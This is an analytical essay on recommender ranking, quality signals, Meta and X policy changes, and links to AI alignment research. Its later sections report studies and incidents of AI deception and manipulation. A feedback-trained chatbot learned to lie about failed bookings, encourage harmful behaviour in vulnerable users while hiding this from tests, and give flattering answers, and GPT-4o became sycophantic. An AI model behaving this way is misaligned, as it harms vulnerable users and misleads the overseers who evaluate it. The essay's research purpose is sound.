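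This description covers posts from friends, groups and pages that a person has already chosen, but a federal judge found in November 2025 that Americans spend most of their Facebook time watching videos, and that Reels is the most-used part of the app (PPC Land, 2026). Meta kept the 2018 term but built a different product around it, spending about $4 billion a year on Reels to compete with TikTok, according to court records.

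### Facebook and politics

In 2021, Facebook changed the formula more directly for posts about politics and public affairs, which it calls "civic" content. According to an internal description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the company would "take away all weight" it had given to predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the researchers' workshop also used a modified ranking for civic and health content.

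This is the clearest case of a large platform removing an engagement signal from one area because it judged the signal to be bad evidence of value there. The change was limited, because clicks, likes and viewing time could still favour an angry post.

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and show more political content to people who seemed to want it. Two parts of the announcement concerned ranking. Meta would drop most of the demotions it applied to posts that its software flagged as possible violations of its rules. It would also rank civic posts from accounts a person follows more like any other post, using signals such as likes and views.

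Neither Kaplan's examples nor the 2026 description shows whether predicted comments and shares regained their weight on civic posts. The description states only that Meta continues to test how it presents political content. It still includes predictions of whether a post is problematic and lists fact-checkers' ratings among the signals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 decision on fact-checking, which covered only one country. Meta seems to have reduced its use of quality scores without giving them up.

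### Twitter and X

Twitter's "healthy conversation" project also dates from 2018. One version had four measures: shared attention (whether people discuss the same subjects), shared reality (whether they rely on the same facts), variety of opinion, and receptivity (whether they listen to one another). According to Stray and colleagues, a prototype used models trained on human labels, and Twitter tested Jigsaw's toxicity model as part of a similar metric. There is no public evidence that Twitter ever added the four measures to its ranking formula.

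Twitter also employed a team to study the ethics of its machine learning. In 2021 the company published an audit that found its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off nearly the whole team in early November, along with about half of Twitter's staff.

The formula that X published in 2026 predicts only what the viewer will do, from liking a post to reporting it. One part of it responds to a complaint about values. It gives extra weight to replies to friends, which was Nikita Bier's remedy for "ragebait". According to JOPR's reading of the August 2026 code, a predicted reply counts 10 times as much as a predicted like, or 40 times if the post comes from a friend. Facebook tried something similar in 2018, and X's approach has the same weakness, because friends also argue with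 each other. X has not published any test of whether the extra weight worked.

Birdwatch, a Twitter project from before the takeover, did better. Now called Community Notes, it lets volunteers write corrections to posts and prioritizes notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. This is bridging applied to notes rather than to the feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that such notes scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. Musk kept and expanded the system, and Meta chose the same approach to replace its American fact-checkers. So the best-known use of bridging spread while both companies were cutting back other work on the quality of what people see.

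### Pinterest

Pinterest has been the most willing of these companies to associate itself with the agenda. Its 2023 Inspired Internet Pledge asked technology companies to tune their products for emotional well-being, listen to people who had been harmed online, and share what they learned. Signing was voluntary, and a company could honour the pledge without changing how it ranks content.

The *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals* is more specific. Pinterest wrote it with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on safety at technology companies. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the guide covers in-app surveys and independent quality ratings, and is meant to inform other platforms' decisions without telling them what to do. Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive,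 used a car crash to illustrate the problem with engagement signals. People can't look away from one, but nearly all would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another.

Pinterest also lets people state a preference for a body type, hair pattern or skin tone, and can then favour matching images. The company counts this as a non-engagement signal that supports inclusivity. The setting suits a product where people search for clothes and hairstyles, but a network built around news and argument has no equally simple equivalent.

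Pinterest's business probably makes it easier to rank by quality. People use Pinterest to plan purchases and projects, so a user who feels inspired may be worth more to advertisers than one who just keeps scrolling. Other companies rank by quality for similarly practical reasons. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in its feed.

### The end of Perspective

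Ranking by quality requires a way to measure it, and Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, the best-known free tool for this, on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers users no help in moving to another service.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Two of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge depended on Perspective's scores, as did the filter that made people more anxious and depressed. Without Perspective, other researchers won't be able to run those rankers or that filter on new posts.

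Those experiments were already harder to repeat than they seemed, because Jigsaw retrained the Perspective model without publishing version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore a standard set of prompts for language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of any text, so a long Reddit post could be scored on its opening alone.

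Hartmann and colleagues make a more basic objection: they argue that the scores don't correspond to how far raters agree or how severe a comment is, because Jigsaw adjusted them to an artificial mixture that was half toxic and half not. A score of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that a third of people would call a text toxic, as researchers often assume, and the thresholds in the filtering experiments are somewhat arbitrary. The random assignment is still valid, so the filter had the effects the researchers measured, but "toxic posts" is a less precise description of what it removed.

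They also point out that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, yet people spent less time on Facebook when researchers hid such comments from them. A comment that makes some people leave may make others more engaged.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve some of the record. Future experiments could use a language model that anyone can download and keep, because no company could then retrain or withdraw the researchers' copy.

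### GreenEarth becomes MySky

GreenEarth, the recommender that members of the Challenge's team were building for Bluesky, has launched. In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) announced in August that the feed had more than 60,000 daily users and had been renamed MySky because most people thought it was about climate change. The research project behind it, based at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, is still called GreenEarth.

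MySky has the same stages as a commercial recommender. It collects posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts on subjects the user has shown interest in, and popular posts from the whole network. It then gives each post one score for how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it, and another for how constructive it is, based on qualities such as reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity and respect. The two scores count equally by default, according to *MySky*, a post by Stray on the website of AT Protocol, the open system that Bluesky runs on.

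As an invented example, suppose one post scores 0.7 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6:

| | Heated post | Constructive post |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mostly engagement (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The constructive post ranks higher by default, but a user who prefers something closer to an ordinary feed can reverse the order. A panel shows where each post came from and how each score affected its position. The team also plans to let people describe the feed they want in their own words and have a language model score posts against the description.

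According to the AT Protocol post, the Challenge showed that bridging feeds "measurably reduce affective polarization". This overstates the result, because only the bridging ranker that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect, and neither bridging ranker used MySky's equal mixture of engagement and constructiveness. The experiment is a reasonable basis for trying MySky, but nobody has yet shown that MySky reduces polarization.

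MySky is also small. Bluesky's own app had about 10.7 million monthly users between April and June 2026, roughly half as many as at the end of 2024, according to *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026). MySky's daily users equal about 0.6% of that number. Comparing daily with monthly users understates MySky's share, but most people on Bluesky evidently use something else.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had promised to make sure that "at least one platform actually does it". The result is a feed that people can choose on someone else's platform, which falls short of that promise but is still unusual. Running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, which a university or a newspaper could afford. In October, Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, invited other builders to "steal our algorithm". If a larger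 platform adopted it, its users would get prosocial ranking without having to look for it.

### Courts and legislatures

Legal pressure on platforms grew sharply in 2026. A US court found Meta and YouTube liable for "addictive" products and blamed their algorithms in particular for mental health problems among young people, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. On August 26, Meta settled a case in which states accused it of designing addictive products for children (ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026)). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's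 Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026)). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The company also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram. A lawyer for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, quoted in Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026), singled out safer default settings, time limits, warnings and age checks. These changes affect who uses the apps and for how long more than they affect the order of posts. But defaults can matter a great deal, as they did when Instagram let people hide like counts.

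Laws that address ranking mostly push towards less personalisation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict personalised "addictive feeds" for children whose parents haven't consented. None of these laws requires platforms to rank by what users say they value. The simplest way to comply with them is a chronological feed. This would probably reduce the time children spend on an app but, judging by the 2020 Meta study, might also show them more posts from untrustworthy sources.

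American law makes such a requirement unlikely. Some observers told Jackson or wrote elsewhere that Meta's concessions would not have survived a constitutional challenge if a legislature or court had imposed them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as a form of expression. A law that required platforms to promote tolerance would interfere with those choices directly. The court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that ranks by its own standards may therefore have a stronger constitutional defence than one that ranks purely by engagement.

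DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, then agreed to a whole set of changes when nearly every state sued. The settlement does show that the company could change more than it had chosen to, but only its data from the next few years can show whether it will lose users as a result.

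### Why companies retreated

The effects of cost-cutting and new ownership at Twitter are hard to separate, because the mass layoffs came within days of Musk's takeover. A struggling company that lays off half its staff will lose most of its research whatever its owner believes. But Musk also openly objected to how the previous management moderated speech, and he could have kept the ethics team if he had valued it. Community Notes survived, perhaps because volunteers do the work and employees don't have to decide what is true.

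Neither explanation fits Meta. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, and its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $46.6 billion, 22% higher than a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Politics is a much better explanation. Meta announced its changes less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and Zuckerberg described the election as a "cultural tipping point" towards speech. Meta also said that its systems were penalising too much harmless content. That may well be true, but people had commonly complained about this for years, so it doesn't explain the timing.

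Evidence of benefit to users doesn't seem to have decided what companies kept, which weakens the fourth explanation, that the changes had no proven benefit. Meta kept "meaningful social interactions" even though it produced no measurable gain in well-being, while some changes with good results remain little known. In an internal test from 2022, Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as people clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reports of useful political discussions by 4.3%, and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found these results in leaked documents.

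Benefit to the company is a better guide to which changes last. Predicted survey answers and penalties for clickbait have lasted, and companies believe that both help bring people back. Fact-checking and demotions of suspect political posts mainly benefit society at large, while the platform gets the complaints. They lasted while politicians and advertisers pressed for them, but when that pressure reversed, Meta had little commercial reason to resist. Competition had a similar effect on the plan to show people more posts from their friends, which gave way to short videos after TikTok proved popular.

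### Did the agenda cause any of it?

Most of these practices began before the agenda or developed separately from it:

| Practice | Began | In late 2026 | Connection with the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys that affect ranking | By 2015 at Facebook | In use at several large platforms | Already under way; the agenda called for more |
| "Meaningful social interactions" | 2018 | Still a leading prediction for posts from friends, groups and pages | The agenda used it as a case study |
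| "Healthy conversation" metrics | 2018 | No sign of them in X's ranking | The agenda used them as a case study |
| No weight on comments and shares for civic posts | 2021 | Unclear since January 2025 | None visible |
| Community Notes | 2021 | In use at X and Meta | A similar idea, developed at Twitter |
| Pinterest's field guide | After the 2021 paper | Available to other companies | Direct: Berkeley researchers helped to write it |
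| MySky | By August 2026 | More than 60,000 daily users | Direct: led by Stray |

Surveys are the most important case because they were the agenda's main recommendation and are the method companies have most clearly adopted. Most of the platforms at the workshop were already using them when the researchers met. Meta announced its survey model for Reels in January 2026, after the agenda had recommended surveys, but the company had more than a decade of its own experience with them and would probably have built the model without the agenda.

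Companies also influenced researchers. The 2021 paper based its account of values engineering on what companies had already done, and company staff helped to write the later papers. Four of the workshop paper's ten authors worked for Pinterest or LinkedIn. Some of them may have used the published version to win arguments at work, since a proposal is easier to defend when other platforms have tried it. Such influence would leave little public evidence.

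Companies have made the least progress on participation, for which the 2021 paper had offered the food charity in Pittsburgh as a model. MySky gives each user control over a personal feed, and Community Notes lets volunteers decide which corrections appear. But at Facebook, X and Pinterest, company staff still set the weights that determine what users see.

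## What did AI alignment research take from this work?

Vendrov and Nixon proposed working on recommenders in 2019, hoping it would prepare researchers to align more advanced AI. The two fields share some problems, but that alone doesn't show that either learned from the other. Citations, shared authors and reused methods are better evidence, and in the earliest examples, ideas moved from alignment research to recommenders.

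### Two methods from robotics

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the 2021 paper on recommender alignment, had earlier studied how robots should interpret their instructions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer expects only grass and dirt, so the instructions don't mention lava. A robot that later encounters lava and follows its instructions literally may drive into it.

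Inverse reward design treats the written objective only as evidence, and assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. Two candidates for the true objective that differ only in how they value lava explain the engineer's instructions equally well, so the robot should treat both as possible and either avoid the lava or ask for help.

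The same reasoning could apply to a recommender. Suppose a company chose its weight on watch time when it had only ordinary videos, and then added gambling streams. The formula gives a stream 2 points for watch time. The company might agree with that score, or it might consider the streams harmful and want to give them −10. Its original choice of weight is equally good evidence for both possibilities. If they were equally likely to begin with, a stream's expected value is −4, and the software should hold the stream back or refer it to the staff.

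In 2021 Stray and colleagues suggested using this method to find combinations of metrics that capture what designers intend. They cited related work on robots, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate objective for each setting and the software infers the designer's true objective from all of them.

They also proposed active reward learning, in which the software chooses what to ask. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) collected algorithms for this in *APReL*, a software library for robotics. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a recent version that starts with a few answered comparisons and a large pool of unanswered ones. The software picks a pair of options, a person chooses between them, and the software updates its estimate of what the person wants before picking the next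 pair. It stops after a set number of questions.

The choice of pair matters because the software learns nothing from an answer it could already predict. Platforms usually choose at random which viewings to ask about, so active learning could in principle help them learn more from the few answers they receive.

### Did either method reach a working recommender?

No commercial recommender is publicly known to use inverse reward design. In 2022 Stray and colleagues wrote that tools for eliciting people's preferences had "not yet found widespread use in practical recommender design".

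The most closely related work to reach a large platform is the model of Twitter notifications that treated "See less often" as an anchor. Smitha Milli worked on both projects, and both involve inferring a hidden goal from something observable. But Milli and colleagues used a different method on Twitter, and they studied users' behaviour to infer what users valued, rather than inferring what designers meant by their formula.

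Another related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal from an expert's behaviour. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) found only a few recommenders that used it, and noted that expert demonstrations are hard to obtain. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) describes a research system that learns a scoring rule that makes recorded "expert" choices as probable as possible. If those choices are just users' clicks, the method will reproduce the flaws in click data.

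Most companies still set their weights in other ways. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), many choose weights through offline analysis and repeated experiments, then apply them to all users for long periods. The paper describes a system at Pinterest that instead uses reinforcement learning to choose weights for each request. This makes the formula more flexible, but people still have to define the reward that the system maximizes.

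Active learning has moved closer to use in real feeds. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that lets people list what they want to see more of or avoid in a video feed. If it is unclear whether a video matches a preference, the tool prompts the user for an answer, a technique its designers took from active learning. It removes unwanted videos and steers the platform's recommender by simulating views and likes in the background. If videos matching a "see more" preference make up less than 6% of the feed over 48 hours, it also inserts some.

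*PILOT* (2025) describes a working system on Bluesky that serves the 2021 proposal's wider aim of giving people more control. Users can react to posts, write rules, or describe what they want in their own words, then inspect and correct what the system has recorded. In two studies, people switched between these controls depending on the task. Neither tool infers a designer's true objective, and both run on someone else's platform.

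### Which version of a person should judge?

All these methods are ways to discover what a person wants, but they don't address what to do if the recommender changes what that person wants. Work on this problem is the clearest example of researchers developing an idea for recommenders and then applying it to AI more generally.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that plan ahead to increase engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them, so these recommenders can increase engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

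Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a general form. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their version adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ comes with its own reward function. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning then roughly maximise:

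total reward = Σ R(what happens at time t, judged by the person as they are at time t)

As an invented example, suppose a platform can show Mia either documentaries or prank videos in each of two months. A month of pranks changes her tastes for good:

| Mia's tastes | Value of a month of documentaries | Value of a month of pranks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 |
| After a month of pranks | 2 | 9 |

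The platform has four possible plans, and their totals depend on who judges them:

| Plan | Mia at each moment | Mia as she was | Mia as she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries, documentaries | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Documentaries, pranks | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Pranks, documentaries | 3 + 2 = 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Pranks, pranks | 3 + 9 = 12 | 6 | 18 |

The standard objective uses the first column of totals, so it favours pranks in both months. The platform loses 2 points in the first month, when Mia still prefers documentaries, but gains 4 in the second because she has become easier to please. Nobody at the company has to intend this. Mia ends up sincerely satisfied, so a survey in the second month would not reveal a problem.

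Carroll and colleagues give a harsher example, in which Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him and gains 100 each time after that, so converting Bob leaves it ahead from the third step. The researchers also prove a more general result for a person who can change only once and permanently. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

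Mia's original tastes may not be the right standard for judging the platform's influence on her. If we replace "pranks" with "opera" and keep every number the same, many people would say that the platform had helped her discover something wonderful. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can change our judgement of the influence without changing the mathematics. The formal model can show that the versions of a person disagree, but it may not contain the information needed to choose between them.

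### Penalising the change

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to limit how much recommenders change users' tastes, without deciding which changes were good. They trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they chose. The model could simulate how their tastes would develop under a new recommender before a company released it.

A penalised recommender maximised the sum of three scores, which rated each recommendation by the user's current tastes, the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a random recommender. The last was a rough stand-in for how people change "naturally". Recommendations therefore scored lower if they suited only the tastes that the recommender had produced.

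| Score for the recommendations | Plans one step ahead | Plans further ahead | Plans further ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement but left users with recommendations that they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty largely prevented this. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised system that planned ahead.

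The improvement in the last two rows also partly results from the experiment's design, because the researchers trained the penalised system on the same scores they used to judge it. All the users were simulated, and the researchers made those with certain tastes more predictable to create an incentive for manipulation. The experiment shows that the method can work if such an incentive exists. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had measured how often recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice.

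### Eight objectives and their failures

The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives. In the table, "doing nothing" means leaving Mia to find the documentaries she already likes.

| The system should maximise | Choice for Mia | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Pranks | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person at the end | Pranks | It ignores every objection the person had earlier |
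| Satisfaction as judged by the person at the start | Documentaries | It can trap people in views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person they would have become without the system | Documentaries | It gives up on helping people to develop in better ways |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how preferences develop | Documentaries | It often permits nothing except inaction |
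| Satisfaction at the next step only | Documentaries | It can favour clickbait, and it can't plan |
| Satisfaction as judged by a version the designer trusts | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Any plan that no version considers worse than doing nothing, unless another such plan is better for one version and worse for none | Documentaries | Often no plan except inaction qualifies |

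Five of the eight would keep Mia on documentaries, which looks like success when the alternative is pranks. If the alternative were opera, the same five would prevent her from discovering it.

Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences can also backfire more directly. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after his preferences have changed and he is miserable. A system whose objective ignores preference changes can therefore still cause them.

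Planning further ahead can reduce a recommender's incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but does its harm later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. But longer planning can also create an incentive to change users in ways that bring more reward later. Planning only one step ahead seems safer in that respect, because it leaves the later reward out of the calculation.

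The last objective in the table is their own proposal. It allows influence that every version of the person would accept, such as teaching a skill that nobody regrets learning. For Mia it permits only documentaries, because her original self considers every other plan worse. The researchers conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

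The argument assumes that the system knows exactly what each version of the person would want. Real systems don't, but the assumption strengthens the argument because the objectives fail even with perfect information. The examples are tiny, however, and prove only that each objective fails in at least one case, not how often it would fail in ordinary use. A designer could reasonably choose an objective that rarely fails in a particular product.

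### Chatbots that learn to please

Carroll and colleagues argued that the usual way of training chatbots has a similar flaw. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's finished answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles judging a system by the preferences people have after using it, because an answer can be preferred for having changed the rater's mind. The analogy depends on simplifying assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect a model to flatter and deceive people even when nobody has asked it to.

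Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on feedback from users instead of paid raters. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama to produce more answers like the approved ones, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

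The conversations covered four situations, and the chatbot learned a different bad habit in each:

- When users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, it learned to encourage them.
- When its attempt to book a ticket failed, it learned to claim that the booking had worked.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

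In the conversations about harmful behaviour, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour. It still gave everyone else good advice, so the average user would see nothing wrong. Personalisation is designed to work this way, because treating the two groups differently earns the most approval.

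Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to fix the problem but improved the test scores, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

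Another remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to a subtler tactic, talking users out of making them. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

No real people took part in the study, and the researchers call one of their setups unrealistic. For the 2% experiment, they wrote profiles implying that the vulnerable users were gullible, although the result held when they left this out. The study is good evidence that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users if that group rewards bad answers, but it can't show how many real users would reward them.

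Williams and colleagues explicitly link their work to recommenders. They cite the 2022 paper as earlier evidence that systems can learn to influence people to get better feedback, and they note that recommenders are already trained on real or simulated users in much the same way, for similar commercial reasons. Micah Carroll is an author of all three papers, so one can follow this line of research from feeds to chatbots.

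### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals affect the result, as they do in a ranking formula. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

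OpenAI's checks before the launch resembled those used to test a feed. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied on the positive results and released the model.

This is better evidence that approval can mislead a developer than the simulation was, because it involved a real product and real users. But it doesn't confirm the more alarming finding about targeted manipulation, because OpenAI described a general change in tone, not a model that picked out vulnerable people.

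In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people come to regret. It may not help in a case like Mia's, where long-term satisfaction is highest if the platform changes her. OpenAI addressed this better when it later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

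### What OpenAI says about time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

Recommender companies have pursued return visits, or retention, for years. For a tool people use to finish a task, return visits are probably a better measure than minutes spent, since a good answer can shorten the visit. But they also include visits from people who come back because they depend on a chatbot for reassurance.

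The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a less favourable picture. It summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the stakes are high, but not how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis or how much its training contributed.

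OpenAI has since repeated its position in its advertising principles, which include "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In a "cynic's take" on this principle, CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law, predicts that incentives will lead the company to optimise for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company planned in May 2026 to extend its advertising pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

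Advertising gives more reason to doubt the promise, because people who use ChatGPT more can see more ads. The promise could still be true. As with Facebook's denials that it maximised engagement, much depends on whether it covers company goals, launch tests, training signals or all of them. Outsiders would need to see the signals and their weights to check it.

### Aligning one model with many people

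A feed can rank items differently for each person, but a chatbot's developer also has to choose some rules that apply to every user. Some alignment researchers have approached this choice with methods that closely resemble bridging.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and identifies any statements that all the groups support. Anthropic then trained a model to follow the resulting rules.

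The choice of measure can change which rules win. Suppose that 700 people belong to one group and 300 to another:

| Proposed rule | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | The two rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| B | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 0.39 |

A majority vote favours rule A, while a bridging measure that multiplies the groups' rates of support favours rule B. Community Notes applies the same principle to corrections. Bridging can find common ground in both cases, but it tends to discard a rule that matters greatly to one group and is unpopular with another.

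Other researchers have tried to elicit people's values instead of their votes on rules. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what a model should pay attention to in difficult conversations. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in a given situation. This method is close to the 2021 agenda's call for informed, deliberative judgement, and it records people's reasons, which a thumbs-up can't do.

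Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than the citations that connect Carroll's papers. Polis was in use for public consultations years before the recommender agenda, so developers of feeds and chatbots could both have learned from it. Voting theory is another shared source. Carroll and colleagues compare combining one person's changing preferences with combining the preferences of many people, and for the second problem they cite work on social choice, the study of collective decisions, rather than work on recommenders.

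### The case that alignment research took little

A sceptic could say that alignment researchers would have reached all these ideas without the agenda of 2021 to 2024. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were already writing about badly specified objectives in 2017. The 2022 paper on preference shifts cites work from 2017 and 2020 for the argument that systems which plan ahead have an incentive to manipulate people. Its penalty follows the pattern of research on preventing "side effects", which are changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that its objective doesn't cover. Other researchers had found sycophancy in language models before Williams and colleagues ran their experiment.

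The sceptic is largely right about where the ideas came from, but some of the earlier work on manipulation was about social media, so alignment researchers were learning from recommenders before anyone wrote the agenda. Recommenders gave them an existing example of a system trained on the reactions of the people it influenced. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues used recommenders as their main example of rewarding satisfaction at each moment, cited the 2021 paper on clickbait, and extended the analysis to chatbots.

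The two fields also share researchers. Hadfield-Menell worked on inverse reward design, the 2021 agenda and the 2022 paper, whose acknowledgements mention discussions with Stray and Milli. Stuart Russell, a prominent alignment researcher at Berkeley, co-authored the 2017, 2022 and 2024 papers. Because the same small group belonged to both fields, it makes little sense to ask which field had an idea first.

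There is much less evidence that alignment researchers took up the agenda's practical proposals, such as its surveys or list of values. OpenAI didn't mention recommender research in its accounts of the GPT-4o update, although companies that run feeds had years of experience with misleading approval signals and short launch tests.

Recommender researchers have kept borrowing from work on language models. Kuaishou adapted direct preference optimisation to learn from its survey answers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues applied the term "value alignment", taken from debates about generative AI, to feeds, and cited RLHF as an earlier way of steering a model towards chosen values.
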